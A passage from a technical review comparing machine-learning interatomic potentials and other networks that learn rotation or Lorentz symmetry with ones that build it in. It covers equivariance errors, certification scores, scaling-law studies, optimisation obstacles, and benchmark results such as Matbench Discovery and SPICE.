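EScAIP's result is the most impressive of the three but the least informative, because its hidden features are rotation-invariant by design. To predict a force, it multiplies the vectors to neighbouring atoms by coefficients computed from those features, with separate weights for the x, y and z directions. The model is exactly equivariant if the three sets of weights are equal, so it has very little to learn. Proteína and VoxMol have no such built-in advantage. VoxMol also shows that a model's outputs can be nearly symmetric even when its features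 are not. Its hidden features for two orientations of the same molecule had a cosine similarity of 0.64, barely above the 0.58 for different molecules.

The equivariance error's share of the loss rises later in the table because the error levels off or falls slowly while the rest of the loss keeps falling. (When EScAIP trained on only 500 or 5,000 molecules, the equivariance error itself went back up.) Imperfect symmetry could therefore matter more as models become more accurate in other respects.

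These percentages measure how much the finished model would gain from averaging its predictions over all orientations, not how much better it would have been with the symmetry in place throughout training. The two quantities can differ greatly. In Mei and colleagues' kernel example, the symmetry reduced the amount of data needed only when it was present during fitting. A small equivariance error is therefore good evidence that a model has learned the symmetry, but weak evidence that it learned everything else as efficiently as an equivariant model would have.

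### Harder targets and a minimal bias

Energies and forces are easy cases because they are scalars and vectors, like PET's inputs. Domina and colleagues also looked for targets on which the model would fail.

One was a number that changes sign when a molecule is replaced by its mirror image. They built it from triple products of bond vectors. Each triple product is the volume of the box that three vectors span, with a sign that depends on their handedness. They trained the model on 800 slightly distorted copies of one small molecule. The model made no progress for about 120 passes through the data. Then the features it needed appeared throughout the network, and both the total error and the equivariance error dropped steeply. The delay arises because the network must combine at least three vectors to form any feature with the right symmetry, and until it does, training provides little signal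 to build one.

Another target was the part of a molecule's electron density that varies most rapidly with angle, which has 17 components for each radial function. The standard model never learned it. After 2,000 passes it predicted values close to zero, and its equivariance error had declined only because zero is symmetric. The researchers then changed just the input layer, replacing plain distances and vectors with spherical harmonics, which are standard functions of direction sorted by how rapidly they vary. Functions up to order 2 did not help, but functions up to order 4 or 8 let the model learn the target. This is a very light inductive bias, because it gives the network richer information about angles without constraining any later layer.

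The richer inputs may matter less in practice than this test suggests. Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues (2026), in *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties*, trained PET on molecular dipoles, polarisabilities, nuclear magnetic shielding and complete electron densities. They found that the richer inputs made little difference, because these targets include simple parts as well as rapidly varying ones.

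Larger models had lower equivariance errors, with a few exceptions, and were also more accurate after averaging over orientations. Imperfect symmetry contributed little to the total error for dipoles, polarisabilities and shieldings, but more for the electron density. The equivariance error of the density's most rapidly varying parts fell by a factor of three to four between the smallest model, with 2.8 million parameters, and the largest, with 65 million. The remaining error fell almost as much, so the equivariance error stayed at least half as large as the remaining error.

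Abbott and colleagues also found a case where built-in symmetry was a handicap. Equivariant networks usually cut off their features at some maximum order to save computation. In a gold crystal, each atom's surroundings are nearly symmetric, so the low-order features almost vanish. They fitted models to one structure of 64 gold atoms and tested them on 99 others. Equivariant models with too low a cutoff often did no better on the high-order parts of the target than predicting zero, because an architecture can guarantee the right symmetry and still be unable to represent the right answer. Nearly all the PET models handled every order, and so did equivariant models with a high enough cutoff, though these needed more computation.

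### Rewarding symmetry during training

An intermediate option is to leave the architecture unconstrained but add a term to the loss that rewards symmetry. *Learning Inter-Atomic Potentials without Explicit Equivariance* (Elhag, Raja and colleagues, 2025) applies such a term to hidden features. Its method, TransIP, passes a molecule and a rotated copy through the same transformer. A small second network then predicts the copy's features from the original's features and the rotation. The loss penalises errors in this prediction, which pushes the transformer towards features that change predictably with rotation, without anyone having to specify how they should change.

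Elhag and colleagues compared TransIP with the same transformer trained on rotated data alone. Both models had 14 million parameters and made five passes through the data. With a million training molecules, the average force error was 255 millielectronvolts (meV) per ångström for TransIP and 600 for the other model. The energy error was 58 meV per atom for TransIP and 120 for the other model. With four million molecules, the energy errors were about equal, but TransIP's force error was still lower.

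This effect is much larger than the loss shares in Shen and colleagues' study would suggest, and it supports the view that encouraging symmetry during training can improve more than the symmetry itself. But five passes is a short run, so plain augmentation might have caught up further with more training. The extra term also needs features for two orientations of every molecule, so equal numbers of passes do not mean equal amounts of computation. Elhag and colleagues report that models with more predictable features were also more accurate, but those models had trained on different amounts of data, which could explain both the predictability and the accuracy.

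### Why 64 potentials split into near-perfect and near-zero

So far, learned rotation symmetry looks good enough for most purposes, but tests of 64 published potentials seem to contradict this. Hänseroth and Dreßler (2026), in *Reference-free certification of machine-learning interatomic potentials*, checked each potential against 14 properties that any exact energy function must have, such as unchanged energy under rotation. The tests need no quantum-mechanical calculations for comparison because the correct deviation is known in advance.

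The rotation test measured how much the predicted energy and forces changed when a cluster of 13 atoms, cut from a crystal of a single element, was rotated in eight random ways. The test was repeated for ten elements. Most potentials with built-in rotation symmetry scored above 0.98 out of 1, and many scored 1.000. PET, ORB and AllScAIP, which have to learn the symmetry, scored 0.000.

The explanation lies in the scale. The score is

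exp(−(ΔE / 1 meV + ΔF / 1 meV per Å)),

where ΔE is the average difference in energy between the rotated and the original cluster, and ΔF is the average difference in the forces after rotating them back. A millielectronvolt is very little. The typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 25 meV. Suppose a potential has a force error of 50 meV per Å, and turning the cluster changes the forces by a fifth of that, or 10 meV per Å. Even if the energy did not change at all, the score would be e⁻¹⁰, or 0.00005, which rounds to 0.000. To score 0.9, the same potential would have to keep the change in forces to 0.1 meV per Å, or 0.2 per cent of its force error. The energy term is also strict, because it uses the energy of the whole cluster. A change of 1 meV per atom adds 13 to the exponent.

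The certification therefore tests whether the symmetry is exact for practical purposes, whereas Domina and colleagues test whether its violation is small compared with the model's other errors. A potential can fail the first test and still pass the second. The clusters may also differ from much of the training data, which would make learned symmetry less reliable on them.

Numerical precision does not explain the split. Hänseroth and Dreßler warn that rounding lowers the scores of potentials that use 32-bit arithmetic, but the equivariant NequIP potentials use it too and scored 0.997. An equivariant design does not guarantee a high score either. Two versions of EquiformerV2, which its developers describe as an equivariant transformer, scored only 0.02 and 0.05.

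If a symmetry needs few copies, a model could learn it with little extra training, but developers still have to train for it. Inversion, for example, needs only two, yet several potentials with built-in rotation symmetry and no built-in inversion symmetry did badly on it. One version of DPA-4-Pro scored 0.994 for rotation and 0.035 for inversion. The largest PET model scored 0.301 for inversion, which is better but still poor.

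Hänseroth and Dreßler do not advise against using unconstrained potentials. PET came close to the best possible scores on most of the other tests, including those for consistency between energies and forces. Unconstrained potentials also do well on standard accuracy benchmarks. Whether exact symmetry matters depends on the calculation. An error of a few meV may be negligible next to larger errors when a researcher compares the stability of two materials, but it can push a perfectly symmetric crystal slightly out of shape and cause errors in software that relies on recognising its symmetry.

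### What averaging over rotations repairs

Users can restore much of the missing symmetry after training. Averaging a model's predictions over a grid of rotations reduces the equivariance error, but the compute required grows in proportion to the number of orientations. Averaging the predicted stress over a structure and its inverted copy removes the inversion error entirely and doubles the compute.

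Simulations of moving atoms allow a method that needs less computation. They calculate the forces many thousands of times, so a program can rotate the structure at random before each calculation and rotate the forces back afterwards. According to Bigi and colleagues, this keeps orientation-dependent errors from building up in one direction and adds negligible computation. If a crystal's symmetry is known, users can also discard any part of the predicted forces that would break it.

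Another approach is to average the predictions of several models. Abbott and colleagues trained up to eight copies of PET from different random starting points and found that the equivariance error of their mean prediction fell roughly as one over the square root of the number of models, so eight models cut it by a factor of almost three. Unlike averaging over rotations, this also reduces some of the models' other errors, but training and running eight models takes about eight times as much compute.

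Averaging over rotations cannot correct an error that is the same in every orientation. Abbott and colleagues saw this when they used PET to predict infrared and Raman spectra, which show how molecules absorb and scatter light, for 7,184 molecules. Most predictions were excellent. The poor ones depended strongly on the molecule's orientation, but averaging over 24 orientations appreciably improved the prediction for only one molecule. The researchers concluded that the model had been trained on too few examples of the relevant chemistry, which made its predictions both less accurate and more dependent on orientation.

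The equivariance error can therefore help identify unreliable predictions. In 44 of the 61 poor infrared spectra, the strong peak with the largest error was among the three most sensitive to orientation, compared with about 14 expected by chance. A user who has no correct spectrum for comparison can rotate the molecule, run the model again and distrust the peaks that move.

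## Does the advantage shrink or grow with more data and compute?

A model with a small equivariance error may still have needed a lot of data and compute to learn the symmetry. To measure how much, researchers train many models of each architecture, vary their size and training time, and compare the fitted scaling laws. Two detailed studies have done this for rotations in three dimensions, with different results. In one, the equivariant model leads by a roughly constant factor, while in the other its lead grows with compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs) used for training.

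### Colliding objects: a roughly constant lead

In *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2025) simulated solid objects that fall and collide. Each scene contains 3 to 10 objects whose surfaces are made of triangles, about 5,500 in all. The network receives the scene at two successive moments and predicts where every triangle corner will be at the next. Free fall is easy to predict, but collisions are hard because the forces change almost instantly and the point of contact rarely lies at a corner.

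They compared a standard transformer with their own equivariant design, the Geometric Algebra Transformer (GATr). GATr respects rotations, reflections and shifts, provided that the direction of gravity turns with the scene. Both models treat each triangle as one token (one unit of input), ignore the order of the triangles and force each object to move as a rigid body, so the comparison isolates spatial symmetry better than most.

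The first experiments used practically unlimited data and between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ FLOPs. For a compute budget C, the best achievable losses were

1.03 / C^0.268 for the standard transformer, and

0.14 / C^0.236 for GATr.

The table is calculated from these fits. Its last column shows how much more compute the standard transformer would need to reach GATr's loss.

| Compute (FLOPs) | Standard loss divided by GATr's | Extra compute needed to catch up |
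|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.3 | 21 times |
| 10¹⁷ | 2.1 | 16 times |
| 10¹⁸ | 2.0 | 12 times |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.8 | 9 times |

Loss falls slowly as compute increases, so a twofold difference in loss corresponds to a large difference in compute. A shortage of data cannot explain GATr's lead, because training rarely repeated an example.

In a second set of experiments, Brehmer and colleagues fixed compute at 10¹⁸ FLOPs and varied the number of distinct training tokens from 2 million (a few hundred examples) to 200 billion. GATr's lead over the plain transformer widened substantially as the data set shrank. Data augmentation closed this gap on the smallest data sets, where training repeated each example thousands of times and could show it in a new position each time. On the largest, where each example appeared once, augmentation made no difference and GATr kept its lead.

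This complicates Welling's view that built-in knowledge makes up for missing data. On this task, augmentation could also do that, given enough passes through the data, but it could not remove the standard transformer's need for extra compute when data were plentiful.

### Where the two lines would cross

The standard transformer's line is slightly steeper, so the two lines would meet if both continued. The losses would be equal when C^0.032 = 1.03/0.14, or about 7.4, so the lines would cross near 10²⁷ FLOPs. Beyond that point the standard transformer would have the lower loss, as one would expect from Sutton's argument.

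The measurements are too imprecise to support this forecast. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the exponent runs from 0.213 to 0.284 for the standard transformer and from 0.212 to 0.267 for GATr. These ranges are almost the same, and each is wider than the difference of 0.032 that the crossing depends on.

If the standard transformer's loss is twice GATr's near 10^17.5 FLOPs, the middle of the tested range, the slopes determine whether GATr's lead lasts. With exponents of 0.284 for the standard transformer and 0.212 for GATr, the standard transformer catches up near 10²² FLOPs. With exponents of 0.213 and 0.267, GATr's lead keeps growing. Both combinations are extreme, but the data are compatible with a wide range of outcomes between them, including a ratio that stays at 2.

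The power laws may stop holding long before 10²⁷ FLOPs, even if their exponents are precise. They were fitted over a thousandfold range of compute, and 10²⁷ is a hundred million times the largest budget tested. The largest GATr models already show a small sign of this, since their losses are higher than the fit predicts. Brehmer and colleagues make no claim about what happens beyond 10¹⁹ FLOPs.

### Molecules: a widening lead

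In *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025) trained interatomic potentials on 34 million neutral molecules, using each molecule once. They compared four networks in which atoms exchange messages with their neighbours. A plain message-passing network (MPNN) has no built-in rotation symmetry. The other three have this symmetry but represent geometry differently. EGNN's features include vectors, GemNet-OC uses distances and angles among up to four atoms, and eSEN has higher-order features like those of tensor field networks.

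| Network | Compute exponent | Fall in loss from 10 times the compute | Compute needed to halve the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| MPNN | 0.142 | 28% | 132 times |
| EGNN | 0.173 | 33% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | 0.255 | 44% | 15 times |
| eSEN | 0.403 | 60% | 5.6 times |

According to these fits, the MPNN's loss is 1.3 times eSEN's at 10¹⁵ FLOPs and 4.4 times at 10¹⁷. The confidence intervals for the four exponents don't overlap, so the differences in slope are much clearer than in the rigid-body study. But the intervals don't account for imperfect tuning. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tuned the other three networks but took eSEN's settings from earlier work because running it took a lot of compute. They also limited every model to a size that fit on one graphics processor (GPU), so the largest eSEN had only 3.7 million parameters, compared with 79 million for the largest MPNN.

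The exponents for the MPNN and eSEN still differed substantially on a more varied set of 4 million structures, which included metal complexes, electrolytes and biomolecules.

### Cheaper substitutes leave the slope alone

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also tested whether the MPNN could gain eSEN's steeper slope without changing its architecture. They first added a symmetry loss, an extra term that penalises errors on five randomly rotated copies of each molecule. The model made slightly better use of additional data, but its compute exponent did not change. Training also took six times as much compute, because the model processed six versions of each molecule. At an exponent of 0.142, that is equivalent to a loss about 29 per cent higher for the same compute.

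This result is relevant to TransIP, whose symmetry term reduced force errors when models made the same number of passes through the data, but not necessarily when they used the same compute. TransIP uses a different loss term from the simple version tested here, so it might still do better.

Next, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained on 1 per cent of the molecules for 100 passes. Without augmentation, the MPNN eventually overfitted and its loss stopped following the power law. With augmentation, it returned to its original power law, with an exponent of about 0.14, while eSEN stayed on its own steeper one, so the gap between them kept growing.

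Brehmer and colleagues, by contrast, found that augmentation closed the gap on small data sets. The results probably differ because the "small" data sets were of very different sizes. Augmentation can make up for missing data, but it doesn't help a model learn more from each training step. Brehmer and colleagues' smallest set held a few hundred examples, so data limited what any model could learn. One per cent of 34 million molecules is still 340,000, and at that size compute was the tighter limit.

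Averaging the trained MPNN's predictions over rotations helped only a little, with the benefit levelling off by 32 rotations, and did not change the exponent relating loss to model size. This agrees with the finding that imperfect symmetry usually accounts for a small part of a trained potential's error. Most of the difference between the MPNN and eSEN must therefore come from what they learned about the energies and forces themselves.

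### Why do the two studies disagree?

The studies agree more closely if we separate the effect of training data from the effect of model size. Both fitted the loss as

L = A/N^α + B/D^β,

where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. If compute is proportional to N times D and the researcher divides it in the best way, the compute exponent is αβ/(α + β).

| Study | Model | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | Resulting compute exponent |
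|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rigid bodies | Standard transformer | 0.91 | 0.38 | 0.27 |
| Rigid bodies | GATr | 0.35 | 0.73 | 0.24 |
| Molecules | MPNN | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.15 |
| Molecules | eSEN | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.39 |

In both studies, the equivariant model's data exponent is about twice the unconstrained model's. The studies differ on the effect of model size. Extra parameters helped eSEN much more than the MPNN, but they helped GATr much less than the standard transformer, and this cancelled GATr's advantage in learning from data.

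The task may explain part of this. Brehmer and colleagues suggest that GATr can represent free movement and gravity with very few parameters, so even small models do well. They think further progress depends on detecting collisions, which requires many ordinary features and gives GATr no special advantage. In line with this, the best use of ten times more compute for GATr was nearly five times the parameters and twice the tokens, while for the standard transformer it was twice the parameters and five times the tokens.

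The architectures differ in more than symmetry. EGNN, GemNet-OC and eSEN all respect rotations exactly, yet their exponents range from 0.173 to 0.403. EGNN's exponent is only 0.031 higher than that of the architecture with no built-in symmetry. Raising the maximum order of eSEN's features from 2 to 4 also steepened its slope, although both versions are exactly equivariant. Much of the widening lead therefore seems to come from richer descriptions of geometry, which equivariant networks make possible but do not guarantee. If so, GATr's nearly unchanged exponent is less surprising, because its features behave under rotation only as scalars and vectors, which makes it more like EGNN than eSEN.

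Other differences between the models could matter too. The MPNN had 5 layers and eSEN had 12, because extra depth helped the equivariant networks but harmed the MPNN. GemNet-OC used neighbours up to 10 ångström away, compared with 6 for the others. The MPNN is also not the best unconstrained design. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh tried a plain transformer that received raw coordinates, but its loss soon stopped falling. That was probably due to the particular set-up, since PET, another unconstrained transformer, learns forces well.

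Counting dimensions does not explain eSEN's slope either, as Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out, because rotation removes only three of them.

### Geometric hints at 100 million molecules

A larger experiment supports the opposite view, that models stop needing built-in help as they scale. *A recipe for scalable attention-based MLIPs* (Qu, Wood and colleagues, 2026) introduces AllScAIP, an unconstrained potential. Its attention layers can receive two optional hints, one about the angles between neighbouring atoms and one about distances between atoms. The table shows how the average error on new molecules changed when the researchers trained models without either hint.

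| Parameters | Training molecules | Change in force error | Change in energy error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | 4 million | +9% | +20% |
| 85 million | 4 million | +10% | +8% |
| 35 million | 102 million | +9% | +15% |
| 85 million | 102 million | +3% | −4% |

For predicting forces, the hints lost most of their benefit only when the model and the data set were both large. Removing them from the largest model slightly improved its energy predictions. It also made simulations with that model about 3.6 times faster, which is a strong practical reason to leave the hints out.

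This is limited evidence about symmetry. AllScAIP lacks exact rotation symmetry with or without the hints, so Qu and colleagues measured the value of supplying useful geometric quantities, not of enforcing a constraint. The evidence that the trend changes for forces also comes from one of four settings. Still, Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained no eSEN model above 3.7 million parameters, so their results don't show whether eSEN's richer features would also lose value at 85 million parameters.

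### Particle jets: when the symmetry is relevant

Particle physics offers a test with a different symmetry. Proton collisions at the Large Hadron Collider produce narrow sprays of particles called jets, and physicists train networks to identify which particle started each jet. The relevant symmetry is Lorentz symmetry, the symmetry of special relativity, which covers rotations and boosts (changes in the observer's velocity). A boost mixes a particle's energy with its momentum but leaves certain combinations of the two unchanged, including the total mass of a group of particles.

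In *Virtues and Vices of Equivariant Transformers*, Favaro, Plehn and colleagues (2026) compared a standard transformer with several designs that use Lorentz symmetry, including some that team members had helped develop. They used three data sets of around 100 million jets and models with tens of thousands to tens of millions of parameters. L-GATr-slim, a simplified relative of GATr, performed best overall.

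The fits in this study include a floor, the loss a model would approach as its number of parameters grew without limit. Jets of different origin can look alike, so even the best possible classifier would make some mistakes.

| Data set | Task | Transformer: floor (exponent) | L-GATr-slim: floor (exponent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLASTop | recognise top quarks from momenta alone | 0.2335 (0.39) | 0.2196 (0.42) |
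| JetClass | distinguish ten kinds of jet | 0.4030 (0.70) | 0.3706 (0.55) |
| JetSet | recognise bottom and charm quarks | 0.4203 (0.50) | 0.4198 (0.46) |

According to the fits, L-GATr-slim's floor is 6 and 8 per cent lower than the transformer's on the first two tasks, so a larger transformer would not catch up. On JetClass the transformer has the larger exponent, but only because it approaches a worse floor sooner. Exponents alone are therefore a poor way to compare models with different floors. Favaro and colleagues did not vary the size of the data sets, so more data might still lower the transformer's floor.

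On JetSet the advantage almost disappears. Bottom and charm quarks form particles that travel a short distance before decaying, so the best clue is how far each track misses the collision point. The networks receive these distances as ordinary numbers, which Lorentz symmetry does not help them use. Similarly, within JetClass, symmetry helps a great deal with top quarks and with W and Z bosons that decay into quarks, because combinations of momenta reveal their masses. It hardly helps with Higgs bosons that decay into two bottom quarks, because the networks can already identify them from displaced tracks.

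Lorentz symmetry helps here even though it is not exact in the data. The beam sets a preferred direction, and the detector distorts what it records. The equivariant networks start with the symmetry and can learn departures from it, whereas networks without built-in symmetry have to learn both from the data.

### Operations are not hours

FLOPs are convenient for comparing architectures because they do not depend on the machine, but users care about running time, and equivariant layers often run slowly on GPUs. In Brehmer and colleagues' experiments, two models with the same FLOPs could differ tenfold in training time, and the standard transformer used the hardware more efficiently. At 10¹⁸ FLOPs, the transformer needed about 12 times as much compute to match GATr, so a tenfold slowdown would remove nearly all of GATr's advantage.

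In the jet study, Favaro and colleagues wrote two versions of L-GATr, the fuller counterpart of L-GATr-slim. One skips multiplications by zero and performs 352 million operations per jet. The other includes them and performs 1,999 million, almost six times as many, yet it trained in 57 hours while the first took 63.

Software optimisation has narrowed the gap, cutting L-GATr's training time from 166 hours to the figures above, L-GATr-slim's from 27 hours to 16 and the standard transformer's from 15 to 9. A difference in numerical precision is harder to remove. The transformer can use 16-bit numbers for much of its arithmetic without losing accuracy, which saves time and memory, but the Lorentz-equivariant networks lost too much accuracy at 16 bits and had to stay at 32.

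Whether the remaining overhead matters depends on the problem. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh fitted their results against GPU-hours on identical hardware, and the more elaborate equivariant networks still improved more steeply as GPU-hours increased. In the jet study, the standard transformer was best when a processor had to classify a jet within about a millisecond, but L-GATr-slim was better on the first two tasks when there was more time. Bigi and colleagues found that unconstrained potentials need more passes through the data, but each pass takes less compute, which largely makes up for this. Lippmann and Hamprecht add that engineers' time is often the scarcest resource in large companies, and that specialised layers take up some of it.

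### Why constrained networks can be harder to train

An architecture may be able to represent a good solution that training fails to find. Temporarily relaxing the symmetry can help, which is one sign of this problem. Some methods add unconstrained layers alongside the equivariant ones and gradually shrink the added layers' contribution to zero, so that the finished model is exactly equivariant. The extra layers make training take more compute. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (2026) instead relaxes the constraint through the model's positional encodings, and reports accuracy equal to or better than that of models kept strictly equivariant throughout training.

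Xie and Smidt (2025), in *A Tale of Two Symmetries*, proved that the equivariance constraint itself can create obstacles to training. If two hidden units have identical weights, they receive identical updates and remain identical. In an equivariant network, the settings where units coincide can form a wall that divides the possible weights into two regions. Gradient descent cannot cross this wall, and the best solution may lie on only one side. A generic network has such walls too, but they don't limit which functions it can learn, because both sides contain the same functions with the units relabelled. Xie and Smidt confirmed this in small two-layer networks, where removing the constraint sometimes let training escape. Their theory covers networks in which the symmetry rearranges the hidden units, as in group convolutions, and may not carry over fully to networks like eSEN.

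The training algorithm is another obstacle. *Equivariance Breaks the Learning Rate* (Manolache and Niepert, 2026) examines Adam, the usual method for training equivariant networks. An equivariant layer has separate weight matrices for scalars, vectors and higher-order features. Adam adjusts the size of each weight's update but does not control the size of the update to a whole matrix. A learning rate low enough for the matrix with the largest updates may therefore be too low for the others.

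In a test on random clouds of points, this mismatch grew with the width of the equivariant network but not with that of a comparable unconstrained one. Manolache and Niepert corrected it by scaling each matrix's update to a set size, and also retuned Adam's averaging of past gradients. Together, the two changes made no difference at a width of 16, but at 256 they reduced the test loss from 0.230 to 0.121. Retuning alone reduced it only to 0.220. Scaling the updates without retuning also generally improved results on molecular forces and other realistic tasks.

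A fault that worsens with width could make an equivariant model's scaling law look too shallow. Brehmer and colleagues trained GATr with Adam and found that extra parameters helped surprisingly little. Manolache and Niepert did not test GATr, but if the fault explains this result, a better optimiser might change the slope used to calculate the crossing at 10²⁷.

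## Do the best models of molecular forces still need built-in rotation symmetry?

Interatomic potentials allow a more practical comparison than scaling laws, because research groups have done their best to train good models both with and without built-in rotation symmetry, and have tested them on the same public benchmarks. A potential that learns the symmetry can now match strong equivariant ones, although an equivariant model led the main materials ranking at the end of October 2026. Energy conservation, a different physical constraint, has been much harder to do without.

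### What the potentials are for

Chemists usually calculate the energy of a set of atoms with density functional theory (DFT), an approximation to quantum mechanics. The computing time grows roughly with the cube of the number of atoms, so one calculation can take hours. A potential trained on DFT results predicts the energy in less than a second.

Researchers mostly need the forces. In molecular dynamics, a program moves every atom slightly according to the force on it, recalculates the forces and repeats. In geometry optimisation, the program moves the atoms until the forces vanish, which gives a stable structure. Phonon calculations use the way forces respond to small displacements to work out a crystal's vibrations, which determine properties such as how well it conducts heat.

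A molecular dynamics step typically covers about a femtosecond, so simulating a nanosecond takes about a million steps. Random force errors largely cancel, but errors with a consistent bias add up. An error that heats the material by a thousandth of a degree per step heats it by 1,000 degrees in a nanosecond. The average force error on a test set does not show which kind of error a potential makes.

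### NequIP and the case for equivariance

Equivariant potentials became standard after *E(3)-Equivariant Graph Neural Networks for Data-Efficient and Accurate Interatomic Potentials* (Batzner, Musaelian and colleagues, 2021) introduced NequIP. NequIP uses the features of tensor field networks to predict an energy, then differentiates the energy to get forces.

NequIP, trained on 133 structures of liquid water and ice, had force errors of 10 to 12 meV per Å, compared with 25 to 43 for DeepMD, an earlier potential trained on 133,500 structures. NequIP's energy errors were larger than DeepMD's, at 1.7 to 12.7 meV per molecule compared with 0.7 to 1.0. Giving energies more weight in training reduced NequIP's largest energy error to 3.9 meV per molecule, but raised its force errors to roughly DeepMD's level or above.

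Since the two potentials differ in many ways, Batzner and colleagues also tested, as a control, NequIP with its directional features switched off, leaving only scalars. With 1,000 aspirin structures for training and validation, the force error was 41.9 meV per Å with scalars alone, 12.9 with vectors added and 8.5 with features up to order 3. In tests on water, the directional features also made the error fall faster as the training set grew.

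The scalar version in this control used only distances between atoms, so it was exactly rotation-invariant, like the full model. The control therefore does not show that a potential needs built-in rotation symmetry. The scalar version lacked directional information inside the network, which an unconstrained model such as PET can also have. NequIP's success is strong evidence for directional features but much weaker evidence for enforcing the symmetry.

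### Two families of potentials

Later equivariant potentials made directional features richer or reduced the computation they need. MACE combines information from several neighbours in each message. Meta's eSEN rotates each pair of neighbouring atoms so that the line between them points along a fixed axis. This leaves only rotations about that axis, which need much simpler products than rotations in three dimensions. UMA, also from Meta, extends eSEN to many kinds of chemistry. Its medium version has 1.4 billion parameters, of which 50 million are active at a time. Training it took 129,024 GPU-hours, or almost 15 years on a single GPU, according to *DPA4* (2026), which introduces a smaller equivariant potential of the same name.

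The main unconstrained potentials are Orb (from the company Orbital Materials), PET (from the Swiss university EPFL) and AllScAIP (from Meta and Berkeley). An "unconstrained" model can still have some constraints built in. AllScAIP builds in translation and permutation symmetry, energy conservation, and the rule that two distant copies of a molecule have twice the energy of one. It learns rotation symmetry and long-range interactions during training.

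Qu and colleagues tested AllScAIP's rotation symmetry on 1,000 structures by comparing the directions of the predicted forces before and after a random rotation. The average cosine similarity was 0.68 with random weights and 0.9999 after training, an angle of less than one degree. UMA also scored 0.9999, so this test is too coarse to distinguish a learned symmetry from a built-in one. The certification in which AllScAIP scored zero for rotation was far stricter.

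### The materials ranking

The best-known ranking is Matbench Discovery, which Riebesell, Goodall and colleagues (2025) designed to test how well potentials can select promising candidates for stable crystals before researchers run DFT. Half of the overall score is F1, which combines the share of predicted stable crystals that are stable with the share of stable crystals that the potential finds. The error in heat conduction calculated from phonons counts for 40 per cent, and the error in optimised structures for 10 per cent.

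Bigi and colleagues trained a PET model with 730 million parameters and compared it with the 30-million-parameter eSEN. Their F1 scores were almost equal, at 0.924 for PET and 0.925 for eSEN, but PET had a lower phonon error, at 0.119 against 0.170. According to EPFL's *A New Reference Model for Machine-Learning–Driven Materials Discovery* (February 2026), PET had taken first place in a ranking that Meta's models had long dominated.

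Seven models have since overtaken it. The table shows selected entries from Materials Project's *Matbench Discovery* page, which includes models added up to 31 October 2026.

| Rank | Model | Rotation symmetry | Parameters | F1 | Phonon error | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | DPA-4.1-Max | built in | 99 million | 0.935 | 0.081 | 0.913 |
| 6 | EquiformerV3 | built in | 30 million | 0.931 | 0.118 | 0.902 |
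| 8 | PET | learned | 730 million | 0.924 | 0.119 | 0.898 |
| 9 | DPA-4.1-Air | built in | 5 million | 0.921 | 0.136 | 0.893 |
| 11 | eSEN | built in | 30 million | 0.925 | 0.170 | 0.888 |
| 15 | MACE-SOYO | built in | 6 million | 0.903 | 0.184 | 0.873 |
| 19 | Orb v3 | learned | 26 million | 0.905 | 0.210 | 0.861 |

The leading version of DPA-4.1 had extra training on phonon data. Without that training, the model scored 0.910 and came third, still ahead of PET.

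PET's result shows that a potential can reach the top group without built-in rotation symmetry, although Bigi and colleagues averaged its predictions over a small grid of rotations. Without this averaging, its error in optimised structures rose from 0.060 to 0.070, compared with 0.061 for eSEN. Its phonon error stayed the same.

DPA-4.1-Air comes within 0.005 of PET's overall score with about 140 times fewer parameters. The difference in the computation needed to run them is smaller, because many of PET's parameters are used for the features of atoms rather than of links between neighbouring atoms. A structure typically has 30 to 50 times as many links as atoms, so wider atom features add little computation.

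### Accuracy and speed on molecules

Results were similar on SPICE, a data set of small organic molecules. Bigi and colleagues trained a PET model with 190 million parameters, making three times as many passes through the data as eSEN's developers had. PET had lower energy errors than eSEN on all seven groups of test molecules and lower force errors on five. Its force errors were higher on the other two, water and amino acids surrounded by water.

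The table adds results from *DPA4* on the same benchmark. The errors are geometric means over the seven groups. PET's means are calculated from the group errors that Bigi and colleagues report.

| Model | Rotation symmetry | Parameters | Energy error (meV per atom) | Force error (meV per Å) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| eSEN, small | built in | 3.2 million | 0.19 | 3.83 |
| PET, small | learned | 14 million | 0.19 | 4.58 |
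| eSEN, large | built in | 6.5 million | 0.14 | 2.58 |
| PET, large | learned | 190 million | 0.10 | 2.21 |
| DPA4-Air | built in | 5.1 million | 0.11 | 2.18 |
| DPA4-Plus | built in | 8.8 million | 0.09 | 1.64 |

The small PET's force error is 20 per cent higher than the small eSEN's, while the large PET's is 14 per cent lower than the large eSEN's. This fits the idea that unconstrained models catch up as they grow. But the large PET has nearly 14 times as many parameters as the small one, while the large eSEN has only twice as many as its small version, so the comparison doesn't show which design makes better use of extra size. DPA4-Plus has an average force error 26 per cent lower than the large PET's, with far fewer parameters.

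In timings on the same type of GPU, PET offered a better combination of accuracy and speed than MACE or eSEN. Bigi and colleagues estimate from these timings that PET and eSEN needed about the same total compute to train on SPICE, despite PET's extra passes. Those extra passes may also be needed only the first time a model is trained. A PET model already trained on a large materials data set adapted to a smaller one in less than a twentieth of the passes needed to train from scratch. Bigi and colleagues suggest this is because the model had already learned the symmetry.

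Equivariant models have become faster too. DPA4-Plus processed atoms 11.9 times faster than EquiformerV3, with almost the same Matbench Discovery score when both were trained on the same smaller data set. Compiling the code and using 16-bit numbers for part of the arithmetic also made DPA4's training three times faster. Neither paper compares PET's speed with DPA4's, so PET's speed advantage over eSEN may not extend to the newest equivariant models.

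### Why AllScAIP leads on Open Molecules

Open Molecules 2025 (OMol25), led by Meta and Berkeley Lab, is a much larger test. It used DFT to calculate the properties of more than 100 million molecular structures. Meta's *FAIR Chemistry Leaderboard* ranks potentials by their average position on seven chemical tasks, such as finding a molecule's lowest-energy shape and predicting how strongly a drug binds to a protein.

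In the ranking that Qu and colleagues published in March 2026, AllScAIP came first with an average position of 3.4, ahead of the best eSEN model (4.1) and the best UMA model (4.9). AllScAIP won only one of the seven tasks outright, while the medium UMA won three.

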